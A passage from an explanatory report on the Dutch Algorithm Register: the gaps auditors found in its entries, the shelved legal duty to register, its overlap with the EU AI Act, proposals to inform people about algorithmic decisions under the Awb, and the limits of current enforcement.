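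It is hard to find a case in which an entry's content led to a news story, a correction or a court challenge. The register has attracted attention mainly for what it lacks. In June 2023 the public broadcaster NOS quoted a critic who called it a sham and pointed out that government bodies had left fields empty. Van Huffelen replied that she had not wanted to wait until everything was perfect, and that careful registration takes time and staff. Some bodies had already improved their entries, and others, including the municipality of Utrecht, had said they would. So public criticism did lead to corrections, but to the register rather than to an algorithm.

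In the same exchange, MPs asked whether the register should reveal, for example, that nationality is a factor in assessing visa applicants' risk. Van Huffelen agreed that the register should show what data an algorithm uses, and pointed to its field for data. That field is useful only if the government body fills it in properly.

Entries in the register are often incomplete or hard to follow. In 2025 State Secretary Van Marum responded to parliament's worries by pointing to the growing number of entries and asking the central government's auditor, the ADR, to check their quality. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports the results. The ADR examined 37 entries from ten national organisations. The administrative fields were almost always in order, but the more substantial ones usually departed from the standard. The "considerations"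 field, where a body should weigh the pros and cons, contained almost only pros. The field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of the entries, and outsiders could not follow a third of the entries.

A sample of 37 is small, and it included no municipalities, which had published about 70% of all entries at the end of 2024. But some entries outside the sample also lack detail. One, from April 2026, describes a recruitment system that is classed as high-risk and already in use. According to its summary, the system gives "objective, explainable and legally compliant recommendations", which sounds more like marketing than a public account. The field for an impact assessment is empty, so a reader cannot tell whether the organisation never did an assessment or did one and left it out. ICTU's respondents noticed the same problem in 2023, when they knew of privacy assessments that the entries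 did not mention.

Registration is particularly weak for purchased algorithms. Five of the ten organisations had no procedure for registering them, and two of them called this a blind spot. It was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register a system, and the ADR advised the ministry to issue clear guidelines on this.

On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), citing de Volkskrant, reported that the benefits agency was still using an algorithm that was not in the Algorithm Register and that the Court of Audit had criticised in May 2025. The agency has used it since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them help before they fall into debt. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted this help, most of them after the algorithm selected them. The Court of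 Audit was concerned that agency staff who investigate abuse could read the notes from conversations with these parents.

The finance ministry had planned for the agency to register its algorithms during 2026, later than the Tax Administration and customs. Parents could have learned from an entry that the algorithm existed, but perhaps not who could read the notes. That depends on how the agency's systems share information, and Nouws had found no field for this in the draft standard.

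## Is registration required by law, and should it be?

Dutch law does not require public bodies to register their algorithms, so the benefits agency broke no registration law by leaving its algorithm out of the register. The government promised a registration law in 2022 but shelved the plan in 2025. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to register only a small share of the systems in the Dutch register. A separate plan would require public bodies to tell people when an algorithm helps to decide their case. That is closer to what Wolswinkel advised, but it has not become law either.

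### From promise to "not (yet)"

On 7 October 2022, Van Huffelen announced in a letter from the interior ministry that the cabinet would require government organisations to draw up algorithm registers (Ministerie van BZK, 2022). In the letter accompanying the register's launch eleven weeks later, the ministry explained that the cabinet first had to decide which algorithms the duty would cover, and wanted to see the final AI Act before deciding. The ministry therefore expected the duty no earlier than 2024 (Ministerie van BZK, 2022).

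In early 2024, officials still planned to make registration compulsory for certain algorithms. According to the discussion paper on Internetconsultatie.nl, they were preparing a bill and expected the duty to start at the same time as the AI Act.

A year later, some MPs had lost patience. In the debate of 28 January 2025, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2025), Koekkoek, of Dassen's party Volt, pointed out that the House had voted for a compulsory register more than three years earlier. She said successive cabinets had kept waiting for the AI Act. The House asked the state secretary to find out whether a legal duty to register made sense.

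Officials at the Ministerie van BZK explored the options for compulsory registration and discussed them several times with a wide range of government bodies. In the *Oplegnota t.b.v. traject onderzoeken mogelijke verplichting Algoritmeregister* (2025), a decision note of 13 June, they concluded that a duty to register would slow registration down, take a lot of time and money, and need an expensive system of supervision. They gave no figures for the delay or the cost. They advised Van Marum to send parliament a letter, which they listed as a decision on "compulsory self-regulation".

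The letter Van Marum sent on 9 September 2025 does not contain that phrase or mention the delay, the cost or the expense of supervision. The Ministerie van BZK (2025) gave other reasons for calling a legal duty "not (yet)" opportune: public bodies had become more aware of the risks, the AI Act had made it clearer which systems were risky, and other measures would bring in more entries.

The main alternative was to develop the Algorithm Framework, the ministry's collection of rules and tools for using algorithms responsibly, into a standard that auditors could apply. An independent IT auditor would judge whether an organisation complied, and the organisation's board would answer for the result to the municipal council or a similar body. National supervisors could also use the audit results.

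So far this alternative looks weak, because an audit cannot achieve much if the organisation has never heard of the framework. In October 2026 Gemeente.nu reported that organisations often did not know the framework and that it was too complex.

In the meantime, the pressure on ministries is political. The House has asked them to register new high-risk algorithms, check them against human rights and report every year. It has also asked for a schedule for registering their impactful algorithms. The Ministry of Economic Affairs (Ministerie van EZ) had 21 entries in the register and aimed, by March 2026, to have registered every impactful algorithm it had identified. The House's requests do not bind municipalities, which use many of the algorithms that residents encounter. There is no sign that the cabinet has since revived the bill.

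### The case for a duty and the case against

Koekkoek argued mainly that a legal duty would make the register more complete. She cited Open State's estimate that it held 2% of the algorithms with a direct impact on people. A duty would probably force each government body to make the inventory that many still lack. Van Marum could reply that the register had kept growing without a duty, but growth is a poor measure of what is missing.

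A legal duty to register would also treat public bodies alike. Residents of Amsterdam can now look up dozens of their city's algorithms, while residents of Maastricht can't look up any of theirs. According to the Ministerie van BZK (2025), the municipalities' association VNG wanted clear limits for algorithmic decisions in general, instead of open norms that each body has to interpret for itself. This is notable because VNG's members would have to do much of the work.

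Others wanted something they could enforce. Kathmann, of GroenLinks-PvdA, asked whether the cabinet would make registration mandatory. Six Dijkstra, of the centrist NSC, was preparing a bill on compulsory tests for risk-profiling algorithms but hesitated about more legislation. He said privacy law already required the government to tell people about partly algorithmic decisions, and that the government almost never did so. Ergin, of DENK, drew the opposite conclusion from the same failure and said a public body without proper safeguards should not be allowed to use algorithms at all. Six Dijkstra's doubt shows that a registration duty needs a supervisor, which makes the officials' point about supervision more serious than their point about delay.

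The objections vary in strength:

- **Definition.** Vermeer, of the farmers' party BBB, asked who decides what counts as high-risk, and noted that most algorithms are of a kind people have used for decades. This was a good reason to wait in 2022. Since then, public bodies have sorted their algorithms into the ministry's categories, which a statute could adopt. Borderline cases would remain, and a wrong classification could then break the law.
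- **Workload.** In 2025 the finance ministers Heinen and Van Oostenbruggen (2025) reported that the benefits agency had 26 impactful algorithms and 20 others, and had published five. They blamed the delay partly on a shortage of staff. But the cabinet wants these entries anyway, so most of the work is the same with or without a law. Supervision is the real extra cost.
- **Overlap with EU law.** Van Huffelen wanted to avoid setting national rules before the AI Act was final. The overlap has turned out to be small.
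- **Formal compliance.** Kathmann warned that even with a full register, people would still wonder what the algorithms do. She favoured a model from civil society organisations that awards stars to algorithms that are published, explained, checked, testable and open. A bare duty to register would secure only the first star. The auditors' finding of empty fields shows that the problem is real, but those fields were empty without a legal duty, so a duty did not cause it.

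Secrecy is a harder problem. Vermeer asked how the tax authority could explain its checks without helping people to evade tax. Kathmann answered that people should at least know that an algorithm had selected them, and could get the details if they objected. In a later letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet accepted that government bodies may withhold an algorithm, or leave out risk indicators that fraudsters could exploit, but said they must be able to justify this. Because the law does not require registration, it is unclear who could reject a poor justification.

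### What the AI Act will and will not cover

The AI Act creates a public EU database of high-risk AI systems. The provider registers a system first, and a public body that wants to use it must then register as a user. Under the act as adopted in 2024, the body's short entry contains its name and contact details, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of its fundamental rights assessment and, where there is one, its privacy assessment. Police and migration authorities register in a section that the public cannot see.

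The summaries would improve on the Dutch register, where a reader may learn only that an assessment exists. But a reader would find less about what data a municipality feeds into a system, or what its officials do with the result, than in a well-completed Dutch entry.

In December 2025 the Ministerie van BZK (2025) told the Senate that users of new high-risk systems would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights from 3 August 2026. The EU has since postponed this requirement. *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the Dutch Data Protection Authority has warned organisations to prepare now for the assessment, which becomes compulsory in December 2027. Registration depends on the same high-risk category, so public bodies will probably not have to register their use of these systems before then either.

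The Dutch ministries had already identified the gaps in 2024, in their paper on Internetconsultatie.nl. The act does not apply to relatively simple rule-based systems, although these have also caused harm. The EU database holds limited information, and the high-risk category might miss algorithms that affect people considerably.

In the finance ministry's figures, the Tax Administration and the benefits agency report no high-risk AI, so neither would have anything to enter in the EU database. Across the whole Dutch register, only about 3% of entries were high-risk in June 2026.

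The government is also working on a technical standard, outside the act, for testing profiling algorithms for bias and discrimination. The Ministerie van BZK's *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* gives the summer of 2026 as the expected date. The standard could improve the algorithms, but it does not oblige anyone to publish them.

### What the government told the Senate

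The route closer to Wolswinkel's advice began in the Senate. In its closing note on the 2021 hearings, the Rathenau Instituut cited him on statutory requirements for explaining decisions and on the possible ban. On 5 October 2022 the justice committee sent the institute's notes to Van Huffelen and asked how they related to government policy and where gaps remained.

She replied on 16 February 2023, in the Ministerie van BZK's *Reflectie op Notities van de Eerste Kamer over artificiële intelligentie* (2023). She thought the options fitted her policy well and that it was too early to say whether there were gaps. She was answering the institute's list and did not mention Wolswinkel, so the comparison below matches her answers to points he had raised, some of them only as questions.

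| Wolswinkel in 2021 | Van Huffelen in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Parliament should write a duty to inform people about automated decisions into the Awb. | The Awb and the GDPR already require explanations. A preliminary consultation may help in thinking about a further duty. |
| Parliament must choose between accepting less explanation and forbidding techniques that nobody can explain. | Public bodies should in principle not use such systems, at least where they have legal effects or a considerable impact. The guidelines already say so. |
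| Should some AI decisions always involve a person? | She proposed no new ban. A person adds little to simple decisions made in bulk. |
| Should impact assessments be compulsory? | Yes, but in step with the AI Act. |
| Parliament should consider giving the courts better tools. | A planned Awb bill would strengthen people's position in court, though not specifically against algorithms. |
| A public body cannot hide behind a private supplier. | She did not discuss this. |

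Van Huffelen and Wolswinkel agreed on much of the substance. Van Huffelen wrote that a public body cannot justify a decision simply by pointing to the algorithm, and that automated decision-making is inappropriate if the body cannot explain the outcome. She also wanted to publish the working rules that officials use to turn a statute into software, which comes close to Wolswinkel's general explanation. They disagreed about legislation. She relied on existing law and guidelines, which he thought insufficient.

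Progress on the remaining points has been slow. Van Huffelen admitted that she did not know exactly how often public bodies assessed the effects on human rights. Almost three years later, the Ministerie van BZK was still exploring how to make the assessments more binding for certain types of algorithm. It promised the Senate an answer by the end of 2026. The Senate had also asked for research into a better way of handling bills that algorithms will carry out. By December 2025, Van Marum had not commissioned the research because no suitable research organisation had time.

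### A duty to inform in the Awb

When the Senate debated the subject on 21 March 2023, Van Huffelen promised to work on transparency under the Awb. The House had also adopted a motion by Van Baarle, of DENK, on how to disclose in every decision whether it was based on an algorithm or a risk profile. The ministries responded with the discussion paper of early 2024, which drew on Wolswinkel's inaugural lecture and his 2022 report.

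The answers they had collected from public bodies show why a notice might be useful. The Social Insurance Bank described its algorithms on its website and in the register, but did not explicitly mention them in its letters to people. The driving-test agency CBR disclosed its automated decisions in an online privacy statement. Someone who receives a letter from either body would have to suspect that an algorithm was used before looking for this information.

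The ministries were nevertheless hesitant. They reasonably argued on Internetconsultatie.nl that, because almost every government decision involves a computer, a notice makes most sense where the algorithm has substantially influenced the outcome. They also feared that a notice could cause needless worry when software applies fixed rules exactly as an official would. This is less convincing, because someone like the applicant in the invented case, who lost her benefit over back pay, may want to contest the rule itself.

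The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent watchdog, thought the duty already existed. It argued that if a public body could not have reached a decision without an algorithm and does not mention the algorithm, the stated reasons cannot support the decision, and the body violates the Awb. On this reading, a new article would mainly spell out current law, but it would still be useful given how the Social Insurance Bank and others write their letters.

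The ministries found the subject too unsettled to decide on legislation, but they called the French rules an interesting inspiration and asked for views, receiving sixteen responses. In a letter from the Ministerie van BZK dated 11 July 2025, Van Marum reported broad support for more openness about individual decisions. The legal scholar Meuwese and colleagues, including Lokin and al Khatib, made the most concrete proposal. They wanted Article 3:46, on the duty to give reasons, to also require a body that uses an algorithm to explain in plain language which data it used and which decision rules it applied. Their proposal is less detailed than the French list because it does not require the body to explain how much the algorithm contributed, but it would have given the applicant in the invented case what she needed.

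Van Marum wrote that more was needed and that the cabinet had to examine changes to the Awb. He still wanted to find out what people need to know to challenge a decision, and whether the rules should differ when an algorithm only selects someone for a check. One idea was to put part of the explanation in the decision and the rest online, possibly in the Algorithm Register. He mentioned as a good example the documents in which municipalities account for their home valuations, a field Wolswinkel had also discussed.

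But Van Marum left the proposal out of the Awb bill already in preparation, so it needs a bill of its own or a later amendment. No such bill is known to have followed. The two plans have also delayed each other. In 2024 the ministries mentioned the coming registration duty when they asked whether the Awb needed new rules at all. In September 2025 Van Marum listed the work on algorithmic decisions among the developments that would encourage registration without a duty.

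### Who can enforce openness today?

The Data Protection Authority has had a directorate for algorithms since 2023. The directorate coordinates supervisors' work, points out risks and supports others, but there is no registration duty for it to enforce. The authority has stronger powers under privacy law. It can act against a public body that fails to give people the information the GDPR requires, but this power does not cover models that use no personal data.

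The authority also has limited funding. Monterie (2026) reports in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* that its budget will fall by €3.1 million to €56.8 million in 2027. Koekkoek noted in 2025 that the cabinet considered the authority's funding sufficient, but the authority did not. If parliament made registration compulsory and had the authority check it, the authority would need more money. By July 2025, the cabinet had designated the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the AI Act, but not the market supervisors.

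Under the Open Government Act, anyone can ask a public body for recorded information about an algorithm, including its source code, unless an exception applies. People who challenge a decision in court can rely on the AERIUS rulings.

A journalist can request documents about the benefits agency's unregistered algorithm, and a parent can ask which personal data the agency holds. The Data Protection Authority could investigate whether staff who look for abuse are allowed to read notes from conversations about help. But an offer of help is probably not a decision that a parent can challenge in the administrative court, and nobody can order the agency to register the algorithm.
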